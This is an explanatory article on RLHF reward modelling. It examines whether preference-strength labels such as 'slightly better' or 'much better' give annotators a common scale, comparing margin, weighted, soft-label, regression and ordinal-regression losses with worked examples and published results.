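# Preference-strength labels and whether they make reward scales comparable across annotators

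## What are preference-strength labels, and why does their scale matter?

A preference-strength label, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better", records how much better an annotator judges one AI response to be than another. Annotators are the people who compare or rate a language model's responses. They give these labels during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of shaping how language models behave. Developers first train a reward model on the annotators' judgments, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. They then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher rewards.

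In that last step, the size of a reward difference matters as well as its direction. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the reward and β sets how strongly rewards change the probabilities. With β = 1, a response whose reward is 2.20 higher than a rival's becomes nine times as likely, relative to that rival, as it was before training. A lead of 0.41 makes it one and a half times as likely.

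Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. Correct ordering is enough when a developer samples several responses and keeps the top one, but under the penalised objective, two reward models with identical rankings can still produce different language models.

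### Choices, strength labels and ratings

Reward models learn from three kinds of judgment. In a plain choice, the annotator picks the better of two responses. A strength label also records how much better it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint. A rating scores a single response, for instance from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

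Developers often collect finer judgments and then discard the detail. Lambert notes that Anthropic reduced its eight-point answers to plain choices before training. Ratings lose detail in a similar way when a developer pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A 5 against a 4 and a 5 against a 1 then both count as one win.

### What plain choices recover

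Most reward models learn from choices through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises relative to the rejected one's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The formula uses only differences, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself, and adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt would change no prediction.

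Running the formula backwards turns choice rates into reward differences. If an annotator picks A over B with probability p, the difference is log(p / (1 − p)). An annotator who picks A 90% of the time has a difference of log 9 = 2.20, and one who picks it 60% of the time has a difference of log 1.5 = 0.41. The first difference is about five times the second, but that doesn't necessarily mean the first annotator cares five times as much.

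That conclusion ignores the source of the variation. Suppose each annotator has a utility u for every response, a number for how good that person finds it, and that each judgment adds a random disturbance to each utility. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes this standard assumption, with disturbances from a Gumbel distribution of spread τ. The difference between two such disturbances follows a logistic distribution, and the choice probability becomes

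P(A over B) = σ((u(A) − u(B)) / τ).

So plain choices let us estimate the utility difference divided by the annotator's noise, which is the random variation in that person's answers to the same question. This ratio can be the same for an annotator with a strong preference and noisy answers as for one with a weak preference and more consistent answers.

| Utility difference, A over B | Noise τ | Difference ÷ noise | Share of choices for A |
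|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 1 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 4.39 | 2 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 1.10 | 0.5 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 2.20 | 2 | 1.10 | 75% |
| 2.20 | 5.42 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 0.41 | 1 | 0.41 | 60% |

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the fall from 90% to 75% as an example, simulating noisier annotators by doubling τ. Halving every utility difference has exactly the same effect. The last two rows describe one person who cares a lot but answers erratically and another who barely cares but answers with ordinary consistency. We can't tell them apart from their choices alone, however many we collect.

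This ambiguity does little harm for a single annotator, and Sun and colleagues remark that one can absorb the noise constant into the utilities. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) face the same ambiguity in *The Missing Coefficients*, where they infer from users' choices how much weight each user gives to different qualities of a text. Multiplying the weights and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so they require each user's weights to sum to one. This lets them compare how two users trade one quality against another, but it also gives every user the same total weight, regardless of how much each has at stake.

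In practice even the choice rate is missing, because annotators usually compare a given pair only once. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that fitting a single outcome per pair could in principle push reward differences towards infinity. The smoothness of the neural network, which gives similar responses similar rewards, largely prevents this. Their simulations suggest that smoothness alone provides some information about strength. They trained a Bradley-Terry model on 50 choices by a simulated annotator who never erred, so choice rates contained no information about strength. The learned sizes of utility differences still correlated at 0.53 with the true ones. However, all the choices in each simulation came from one utility function, so the result applies only to strength within a single set of preferences.

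### Adding up across people

A person's utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change what the person prefers, even when the options involve risk. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine a system that must choose between a risky action, usually good and occasionally catastrophic, and a safe action with mediocre results. If the risky action fails one time in ten, the safe one is better whenever the drop from mediocre to catastrophic is more than nine times the gain from mediocre to good. This rule depends on the ratio of two differences in one person's utilities, which stays the same when the unit changes. Preference strength therefore has a clear meaning for a single annotator, without any comparison between people.

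Rescaling one person's utilities can change which response has the highest total across people. Suppose Ann prefers response X to response Y by 1, and Ben prefers Y to X by 2. The total favours Y by 1. If we double Ann's utilities, the two responses tie, and if we multiply them by more than two, X wins, even though Ann's preferences haven't changed. Adding a constant to her utilities would make no difference, because it raises the totals for X and Y equally. A sum across people therefore needs a common unit but not a common zero. When the reward is meant to represent an average over people, even the order of responses, which Sun and colleagues treat as sufficient, depends on the units.

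Standard reward learning combines annotators' preferences without establishing a common unit of strength. It fits one reward function to everyone's choices, so a reward difference of 2.20 may mean that nine in ten annotators chose A, perhaps each with only a slight preference. Halpern and colleagues show that, in an idealised case with unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the rewards rank responses by Borda score, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. Borda scores favour broad acceptability over depth of support, and the classic complaint is that they favour bland options.

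Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how far the fitted reward can be from their target, the population's average utility. In their example, 70% of people prefer option 1 to option 0 by 1, the other 30% prefer option 0 by 10, and everyone has noise of 1. Average utility is 2.3 higher for option 0. But option 1 gets about 51% of the choices, because the majority picks it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the fitted reward is 0.05 higher for option 1. Making the minority's preference even stronger barely changes the fitted reward, since they already choose option 0 nearly every time. The paper also proves, for linear utilities and normally distributed data, that standard reward learning gives less weight to people whose choices vary less.

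The example's conclusion depends on both groups having equal noise. If the minority instead preferred option 0 by only 1 and had a tenth of the majority's noise, every choice probability would stay the same, but average utility would favour option 1 by 0.4, and the fitted reward would rank the options correctly. The same choices can therefore support opposite conclusions about which option is best on average, depending on whether the minority cares more or answers more consistently.

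There is evidence that annotators differ in how consistently they answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sorts the annotators of PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, by consistency. The most consistent annotators gave significantly higher harm ratings than the least consistent. In simulated panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators flipped the majority verdict on 17 prompts, compared with drawing from everyone. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11. Treating annotators as interchangeable therefore affects the results. The average ratings don't show whether the consistent annotators saw more harm or wrote higher numbers for the same harm.

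Some models let annotators differ by multiplying a shared reward difference by a personal number β. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) review several of these models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and interpret β as reliability or expertise. But an annotator with ordinary noise who cared β times as much would make the same choices, so calling β reliability is an assumption. Liu and colleagues add that one number per person may be too few, since someone can be reliable on one type of prompt and careless on another. They regard the choice of target, such as an average utility or a subgroup's utility, as the central statistical problem.

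In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume a common unit by placing every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and giving all users the same noise. Two users who each pick A over B 90% of the time then prefer A by the same amount, and with enough repeated choices from each user, a developer could find the option with the highest average utility. But real users may supply only one comparison each, and Gölz and colleagues prove that every method then does badly on some populations. For example, if users would pick an option with utility 1 over an option with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, the option with the highest average utility can offer about 2.5 times the average utility of the one selected.

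### What strength labels seem to offer

Choices alone don't show how much people care, and strength labels seem to solve this by asking them. Suppose Ann marks X "slightly better" and Ben marks Y "significantly better". If the developer turns these labels into 1 and 2, the total favours Y. The extra question takes annotators more effort, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that people may have trouble judging the strength of their own preferences. But the answers can still be useful. For example, if an annotator strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, the developer can infer that the annotator prefers B to C without asking for that comparison.

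That inference is safe only if both labels came from a scale used in the same way. Each annotator has thresholds, the differences at which that person moves from one label to the next. Suppose Ann and Ben both see a difference of 1.5, measured in a unit they share. Ann uses "significantly better" only for differences above 2, while Ben uses it for anything above 1. Their intensity, or how much they care, is identical, but their labels differ because of scale use, the way each turns a judgment into a label. Two people can also choose the same label and care to very different degrees. The labels don't determine the unit either, because multiplying a person's utilities and thresholds by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged.

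Strength labels can improve a reward model, for example when the training loss requires a larger reward difference for pairs marked "significantly better". That improvement is only weak evidence that the labels give annotators a common unit, which a developer would need in order to add Ann's preference to Ben's. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, their calibration and the behaviour of the language models they train. Held-out accuracy measures how often the reward model predicts which response an annotator picked, and Ann picks the same responses whether her unit is large or small. Labels could raise that accuracy merely by marking the pairs on which annotators were unsure, which would give the developer a better reward model but no grounds for saying that Ben cares more than Ann.

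## How do reward-model losses use strength labels, and do they help?

To use strength labels in a training loss, developers have to convert them to numbers, usually with a short table they write by hand. The same table applies to every annotator, so "significantly better" gets the same number whoever chose it. The main methods differ in where they put that number in the loss.

### Where the number enters

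**Margins.** Meta's Llama 2, a language model from 2023, is the best-known case. Its annotators picked the better of two responses and marked it as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The developers turned the label into a margin m and subtracted it inside the logistic function:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

With m = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. With a positive margin, the chosen response needs a bigger lead to reach the same loss. A pair with a margin of 3 and a lead of 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a tied pair under the ordinary formula. For the four labels from strongest to weakest, Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and also a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Both sets are evenly spaced, so the margin grows as much from "slightly better" to "better" as from "better" to "significantly better".

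**Weights.** Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the number outside the logistic function:

loss = −m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by m, which is 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better". This has the same effect as including each "much better" pair in the dataset three times, and it doesn't require a lead of any particular size. Suppose an annotator marks a pair "much better" and the reward model scores the preferred response higher by only 1. The ordinary loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. If the model instead scores the preferred response lower by 3, the losses are 3.05, 9.15 and 6.00. The scaled loss thus penalizes bad mistakes more than the margin loss does, but penalizes correct predictions with a small lead less. Wang and colleagues worry that the margin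 loss could push a model away from predictions it already gets right.

Yang, Qu and Tan (2024) kept the scaled loss in *INF Outcome Reward Model* but changed its weights from 3, 2 and 1 to 10, 3 and 1 because the reward model performed better with the new weights.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" (2024) collected preference labels at four levels of strength but trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". Discarding the other pairs amounts to giving the four levels weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

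**Soft labels.** A plain choice tells the reward model that A beats B with probability 1. A soft label replaces that 1 with a target probability q:

loss = −q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B).

The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, so a target of 75% corresponds to a reward difference of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives every annotator the same definition, but they now have to estimate how many people would prefer the response instead of how strongly. If everyone slightly preferred one response, the correct label would be the strongest one available.

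In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) compute the target from ratings as q = σ(γ × rating gap). In their illustration, the target is 95% when a response rated 10 is compared with one rated 1, and 70% when it is compared with one rated 7. Setting σ(d) equal to the target gives a reward gap of d = γ × rating gap, so γ is the reward difference per rating point. They tuned γ for accuracy on validation data and used one value for the whole dataset.

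**Regression.** A reward model can also learn to predict ratings directly, by minimising the squared error (r − s)², where s is the rating. The best prediction is then the average rating annotators would give. Wang and colleagues trained such a model on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, and its outputs keep the same scale, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 0 means not helpful. By contrast, the rewards from their best Bradley-Terry model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, and a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected.

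Unlike comparisons, regression is affected by differences in how annotators use the rating scale. If Ben rates everything one point higher than Ann does, responses that only Ben rates get higher rewards. The extra point cancels out when Ben rates both responses to a prompt, but a difference in how widely the two spread their ratings doesn't. If Ann rates responses A and B as 3 and 2, and Ben rates them as 4 and 1, regression gives A an average lead of 2 points, three-quarters of which comes from Ben.

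*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method related to regression, in which the model assigns a probability to each rating on a finite scale. Training raises the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response. An optional step uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to concentrate each response's probability in the matching part of the scale. This ties the rewards to the labels, but people may still disagree about where "good" begins.

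**Offsets.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. It treats the change in a response's probability as an implied reward, r̂ = β log(new probability / original probability), and puts r̂ into the Bradley-Terry loss. In this formula β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original model, which makes it the inverse of the β in e^(βr). Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a margin Δ, which they call an offset:

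loss = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) − Δ), with Δ = α log(score gap).

With α = 1 and ratings on a seven-point scale, a gap of one point gives an offset of 0, a gap of two gives 0.69, and the largest gap, six, gives 1.79. The logarithm keeps extreme ratings from dominating. The offset applies directly to the language model's probabilities, without a separate reward model.

| Method | Use of the label | Numbers, strongest label first |
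|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, larger margins | Margin | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Llama 2, smaller margins | Margin | 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Margin or weight | 3, 2, 1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Weight | 10, 3, 1 |
| Llama 3 | Filter | keep, keep, drop, drop |
| Liu and colleagues | Target probability | 100%, 75%, 50% for a tie |
| Amini and colleagues | Offset | log of the rating gap |

The tables give the same labels different weights, so a pair with the top label counts three times as much as a "slightly better" pair in one scaled loss and ten times as much in the other.

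### Two annotators with the same choices

Suppose Ann and Ben each compare A and B many times, and each picks A 75% of the time. They differ only in wording. Ben marks whichever response he picks as "significantly better", and Ann marks whichever she picks as "slightly better". A developer uses Llama 2's larger margins, so m is 3 for Ben and 1 for Ann, and fits a reward difference d to each person's answers separately. The average loss is

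−0.75 log σ(d − m) − 0.25 log σ(−d − m).

Each choice of A pushes d up with force σ(m − d), and each choice of B pushes it down with force σ(m + d). The loss is lowest where the two balance:

0.75 σ(m − d) = 0.25 σ(m + d), which gives e^d = e^m + √(e^(2m) + 3).

With no margin, e^d = 3, so the reward difference d is 1.10 for both people. With the margins, it is 1.78 for Ann and 3.70 for Ben. They made the same choices equally often, but Ben's fitted reward difference is about twice as large because he uses a stronger word.

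A large margin keeps the loss high even after the reward model predicts the right choice rate. When the reward difference is 1.10, it is still far below the margin on Ben's choices of A, so each of those choices raises it with a gradient of 0.87, compared with 0.25 without a margin. Each choice of B lowers it with a gradient of 0.98, but there are only a third as many of them. The difference therefore keeps growing until it passes 3.

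Under the penalised objective with β = 1, training the language model with a reward difference of 1.10 triples the probability of A relative to B. Ann's labels multiply it by about six and Ben's by about 40.

Ben may use stronger words than Ann for the same strength of preference, in which case the doubling comes entirely from how they use the scale. Or he may care more than Ann, in which case some difference is right, although its size still comes from the developer's table. The choices and labels are the same in both cases, so the loss can't distinguish them.

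The effect on the shared reward is easier to see when Ben and Ann disagree. Suppose Ben picks A 75% of the time and Ann picks B 75% of the time, with the same wording habits as before, and we fit a single reward difference to all their answers. Using only their choices, A and B get equal rewards. The table below shows the results of the other methods. For the methods that use ratings, it assumes Ben's ratings always differ by three points and Ann's by one.

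| Method | Ben alone | Ann alone | Both, when they disagree (positive favours Ben's choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choices | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | 3.70 | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Margins of 1 and 1/3 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.17 |
| Weights of 3 and 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Weights of 10 and 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.87 |
| Soft labels of 100% and 75% | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3's filter | 1.10 | no data left | 1.10 |
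| Regression, in rating points | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Offset, log of the rating gap | 1.87 | 1.10 | 0.28 |

Every method that uses the labels favours Ben. The scaled loss multiplies all of Ben's losses by 3, so in the pooled data each of his answers counts as much as three of Ann's. It has no effect when we fit each person alone, because the scaling doesn't change where the loss is lowest. Llama 3's filter favours Ben most, since it removes all of Ann's answers from the dataset. A real reward model won't reach these exact values, because developers often pass over the data only once and the network must fit many pairs together, but the methods still favour Ben.

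Labels can add information beyond a person's choices when that person varies them. Suppose Ben says "much better" when he picks A and "slightly better" when he picks B. The scaled loss then triples the weight of his choices of A, which turns odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1 and raises his difference from 1.10 to 2.20. This compares two of Ben's own answers, so his general tendency to use strong words matters much less. The exact size of the increase still depends on the table.

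### Evidence from training experiments

Meta tested its margins on held-out helpfulness comparisons, measuring how often the reward model gave the higher reward to the response the annotator had picked.

| Margins | "Significantly better" | "Better" | "Slightly better" | "Negligibly better / unsure" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
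| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The average gain was about half a point. It was largest for "significantly better" pairs, at 1.6 points with the larger margins, but those margins slightly reduced accuracy on the closest pairs. They also pushed rewards towards two clusters, one high and one low. Meta's developers saw this as a reason to work on calibration, since the later reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the reward distribution.

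A year later, Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3, reporting that its benefit diminished as they collected more data. They kept collecting the labels but used them only to filter data. Liu and colleagues criticise this as a waste of annotators' time and of the information in the weaker labels. But we'd expect diminishing returns if labels mostly make each comparison more informative, because more comparisons can supply the same information. Amini and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews or less toxic text, the offset helped most with small datasets.

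The best direct comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained all their reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, using ratings and strength labels for the same prompts and responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score a designated better response above a worse one.

| Training loss | From scratch | Starting from the helpfulness regression model |
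|---|---|---|
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |

Using preference strength as a margin in the loss did not raise the overall score of a model trained from scratch, but using it to weight the loss raised the score by 1.2 points. Regression on ratings did about as well as the weighted loss. Training on the ratings first and then on the comparisons gave the best results, which suggests that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information.

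These differences are small enough to call for caution, because the researchers reported only the highest RewardBench score for each setting after trying three learning rates and up to four saved versions of the model. Each figure is therefore the best of up to twelve attempts on the test itself. The overall scores also combine gains and losses. Compared with the model trained on the regular loss, the one trained on the scaled loss scored 3.2 points higher on hard chat questions and 2.7 higher on safety, but 1.9 lower on reasoning.

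The advantage largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues used the same three losses in DPO to train language models. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the regular, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, give or take nearly three points. On AlpacaEval, another automated comparison, they scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. The scaled version was also slightly ahead on a third test. The researchers take this as support for modelling preference strength, but the intervals are too wide for these results to add much.

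Amini and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using people's seven-point ratings of summaries to set the offsets. GPT-4 preferred this model's summaries to those from ordinary DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of comparisons at five sampling temperatures. With 100 test prompts at each temperature, only the 62% is clearly different from an even split.

Soft labels have produced larger gains, though under more favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues had a strong reward model score pairs of responses, converted its scores into probabilities and drew simulated labels from them. They trained smaller reward models on labels with two, three or five levels. A one-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% on RewardBench with two levels, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. A two-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% with two levels and 85.8% with either three or five. On held-out pairs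 from the training dataset, the gains were under half a percentage point.

Their theory helps explain such gains. It assumes that, for every pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. Graded labels and plain choices then give every possible reward model the same expected loss, so with unlimited data both would lead to the same rewards. Graded labels help because they reduce random error. Even when the assumption holds, they add no information about how much people care beyond what a large enough set of plain choices would provide.

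Ann and Ben break the assumption in the version where both pick A 75% of the time. Ben's average label is 75%, but Ann's is 62.5% because she never goes above "slightly better". In a population of just these two, the average label would be 69%, even though 75% of choices favour A. The simulated annotators couldn't have this problem because the researchers drew every label by the same rule.

In many of the other successful experiments, the strength labels also came from a single source. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4's ratings and, separately, Reddit users' net votes on answers. Their method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 73.0 to 75.6 with the GPT-4 ratings, and raised the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 6.49 to 7.23 with the votes. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o label every pair, and their model led the RewardBench ranking in December 2024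 with 95.1, although they had also changed the model's final layers and averaged two trained models. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 assign labels modelled on Llama 2's, and the resulting margins raised accuracy on a set of human choices from 60.8% to 61.7%.

These results show that strength information can improve a reward model when a single judge or formula supplies all of it. They don't show that labels from different people are comparable, because no two annotators' labels had to share a scale. Qin and colleagues also propose a margin that needs no strength labels. It equals the average gap between the reward model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses in a batch, and it is applied to pairs whose gap is below that average. They report that this method also improves accuracy, so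 a margin may help for reasons largely unrelated to annotators' stated preference strength.

Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and its main benchmark, RewardBench, has known contamination, meaning that some of its test material has ended up in training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* therefore reports one of its averages without RewardBench. On the three remaining benchmarks, its "good", "normal" and "bad" labels raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size. Better data may matter more than the choice of loss. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer collection of human preferences covering more tasks and languages, reports reward models that scored about ten points above the previous best on two harder benchmarks.

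### Merging labels before training

Wang and colleagues tried to get annotators to use the labels the same way by defining them. Annotators were to choose "slightly better" only when the responses were equally correct, followed instructions equally well, and differed only in minor points of clarity or formatting. If one response was correct and the other wasn't, they were to choose "much better". In one example, the prompt asks for list markers in lower-case letters, and one response uses capitals. The guidelines rate the other response "much better", partly because of the capitals and partly because the response that uses them also contains factual errors.

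Rules like these should reduce differences in how annotators use the scale, but they also make the label depend more on the kind of fault than on how the annotator feels about it. An annotator who barely minds a wrong answer to a trivial question should still write "much better". The labels become more comparable as judgments against a shared standard, but less useful as measures of how strongly each annotator feels.

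The researchers gave each pair to three to five annotators and coded their answers from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie. An annotator could also mark both responses as invalid, and those answers were left out. The remaining labels went through four steps before training:

1. For each pair, keep the three labels closest to one another.
2. Discard the pair if those three span more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs. For example, labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points.
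3. Average the three labels and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Discard the pair if the result is zero, as with −1, −1 and 1. This applied to 22% of the pairs that remained.

The final dataset had 7,118 of the original pairs, which numbered about 10,000. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the original labels to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after they removed zeros.

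Wang and colleagues read the final figure as a sign of reliable data. The cleaning helped the reward model. When they put back the pairs with widely spread labels, the best scaled model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and when they also used every label instead of the closest three, it fell to 92.3. The total drop of 1.4 points is slightly larger than the scaled loss's gain over the regular loss. But the rise in kappa is weak evidence that annotators share a scale. Keeping the closest labels and dropping the pairs where even those disagree would raise agreement in almost any group, however its members use the scale, so the figure that describes the annotators is the 0.489 measured before cleaning.

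Merging can also hide differences in scale use. If two annotators write "slightly better" and a third writes "much better", the average of 1, 1 and 3 rounds to 2, so the pair is trained on as "better", which none of them chose. If a fourth annotator also writes "slightly better", the first step drops the 3 and the merged label is 1. Whether the third annotator's label counts therefore depends on how many other people labeled the pair. The procedure also treats someone who habitually uses strong words the same as someone who has an unusually strong preference about that pair.

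The rules also mean that in every pair that survived, the labels that went into the average all favoured the same response. Labels on opposite sides differ by at least two points, and by exactly two only when they are −1 and 1. The average of any mixture of those rounds to zero. If one annotator strongly preferred response 1 and two slightly preferred response 2, the pair was discarded. If a fourth annotator joined the majority, the pair stayed but the strong preference was left out of the average. The training data therefore contain no conflicts of this kind, which are the cases where a developer would most need to know whether one person's strong preference outweighs several weak ones.

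The merged strength labels correlated at 0.90 with the differences in the responses' helpfulness ratings. When two responses had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons revealed distinctions that the five-point scale missed. But annotators rated the responses just before comparing them, and a person who uses the extremes of one scale may well use the extremes of the other. That would produce a high correlation even if annotators don't agree on what the extremes mean.

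### What accuracy on pairs can show

Nearly all of these reward-model tests count how often a reward model puts the right response first, which depends only on the sign of each reward difference. Suppose Ann and Ben label different prompts, and each picks the better response 75% of the time. A reward model trained with margins might learn reward differences of 1.78 on Ann's prompts and 3.70 on Ben's, while one trained without margins learns 1.10 on both. Both models' rankings match each person's choices 75% of the time. A third model with differences of 3.70 on Ann's prompts and 1.78 on Ben's would score the same.

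The language models trained on these rewards would still differ. With β = 1, the first reward model would shift the odds between two responses about 40-fold on prompts like Ben's and six-fold on prompts like Ann's. A benchmark such as RewardBench can't detect this difference, because it only checks whether the approved response to a prompt scores higher than the other response in its pair. Multiplying every reward on half of the prompts by ten would leave the benchmark score unchanged.

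Calibration, which compares predicted probabilities with actual choice rates, is a stricter test. A lead of 3.70 predicts that Ben will choose A 98% of the time, and a lead of 1.78 predicts that Ann will choose it 86% of the time, but both choose it 75% of the time. The test would show that both leads are inflated and that a lead of 1.10, which predicts 75%, fits both people better. Even then, Ann's and Ben's rewards wouldn't share a common unit, because choices show the strength of each person's preference only relative to the noise in that person's choices.

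The accuracy figures do show that strength labels identify easier and harder pairs. Even without margins, Llama 2's reward model predicted 79.1% of choices marked "significantly better" and only 54.5% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". This pattern requires only that each annotator use stronger labels for clearer cases, not that annotators share a scale. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that their scaled loss reduces the effect of annotator mistakes, which are more common on close pairs, by giving those pairs less weight.

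A developer could replace the hand-set numbers with thresholds learned from the data, or correct each annotator's labels separately. Even then, the developer would need evidence from outside the labels to show that Ben's "significantly better" reflects a larger benefit than Ann's "slightly better". Such evidence could include how much each would pay to get the response they prefer.

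## Can a reward model learn what each label means?

A developer can estimate from the training data how large a difference "much better" stands for, instead of writing a table of margins. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for graded answers, treats each label as a rough measurement of an unobserved number. It estimates that number for each pair of responses, along with the thresholds that separate one label from the next.

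### From a hidden difference to a label

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which makes the case for ordinal regression in research on how people use computers, starts with the path from a person's mind to the answer. For a comparison of responses A and B, that path has three steps:

1. The responses differ in reward by d = r(A) − r(B).
2. The annotator perceives this difference with a random disturbance, so the same pair can seem closer on one day than on another.
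3. Thresholds cut the line of possible differences into intervals, and the annotator gives the label of the interval that contains the perceived difference.

If the disturbance follows a logistic distribution, the result is the ordered logit model. Put the labels in order from "B much better" to "A much better", and let ζ_k be the threshold between label k and the next one up. Then

P(label k or lower) = σ(ζ_k − d), and P(label k) = σ(ζ_k − d) − σ(ζ_(k−1) − d).

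With four labels and thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, the probabilities are as follows.

| Reward difference d | "B much better" | "B slightly better" | "A slightly better" | "A much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% | 38% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 22% | 46% | 27% |
| 3 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 73% |

The last two columns sum to the chance that the annotator prefers A, which is σ(d), as in the Bradley-Terry model. That model is ordinal regression with a single threshold at zero.

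Fitting the model means finding the rewards and thresholds that make the annotators' labels most probable, by minimising −log P(label given). The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, whereas Llama 2's margins are set by hand with equal steps between labels.

### Learning rewards and thresholds together

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models this way on HelpSteer2, the dataset Wang and colleagues used, and on its successor HelpSteer3. Labels in both run from −3 to 3, so six thresholds separate the seven labels. Training adjusts the thresholds and the neural network together. In the symmetric version, "A much better" begins as far above zero as "B much better" begins below it, which leaves three thresholds to learn. The asymmetric version learns all six separately. A third version, the all-threshold loss, replaces the probability model with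 a penalty for each threshold that the reward difference falls on the wrong side of.

All three versions use one set of thresholds for the whole dataset. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, with no record of who gave the label.

Joint learning has a technical problem. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the rewards and thresholds already place every training example in the right interval, multiplying them all by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. Suppose "A much better" starts at 2 and a pair with that label has a reward difference of 3, which gives a loss of 0.31. Doubling both numbers cuts the loss to 0.13, and multiplying them by ten instead brings it close to zero. Because the formula fixes the noise at 1, enlarging everything else amounts to assuming that annotators answer with less noise.

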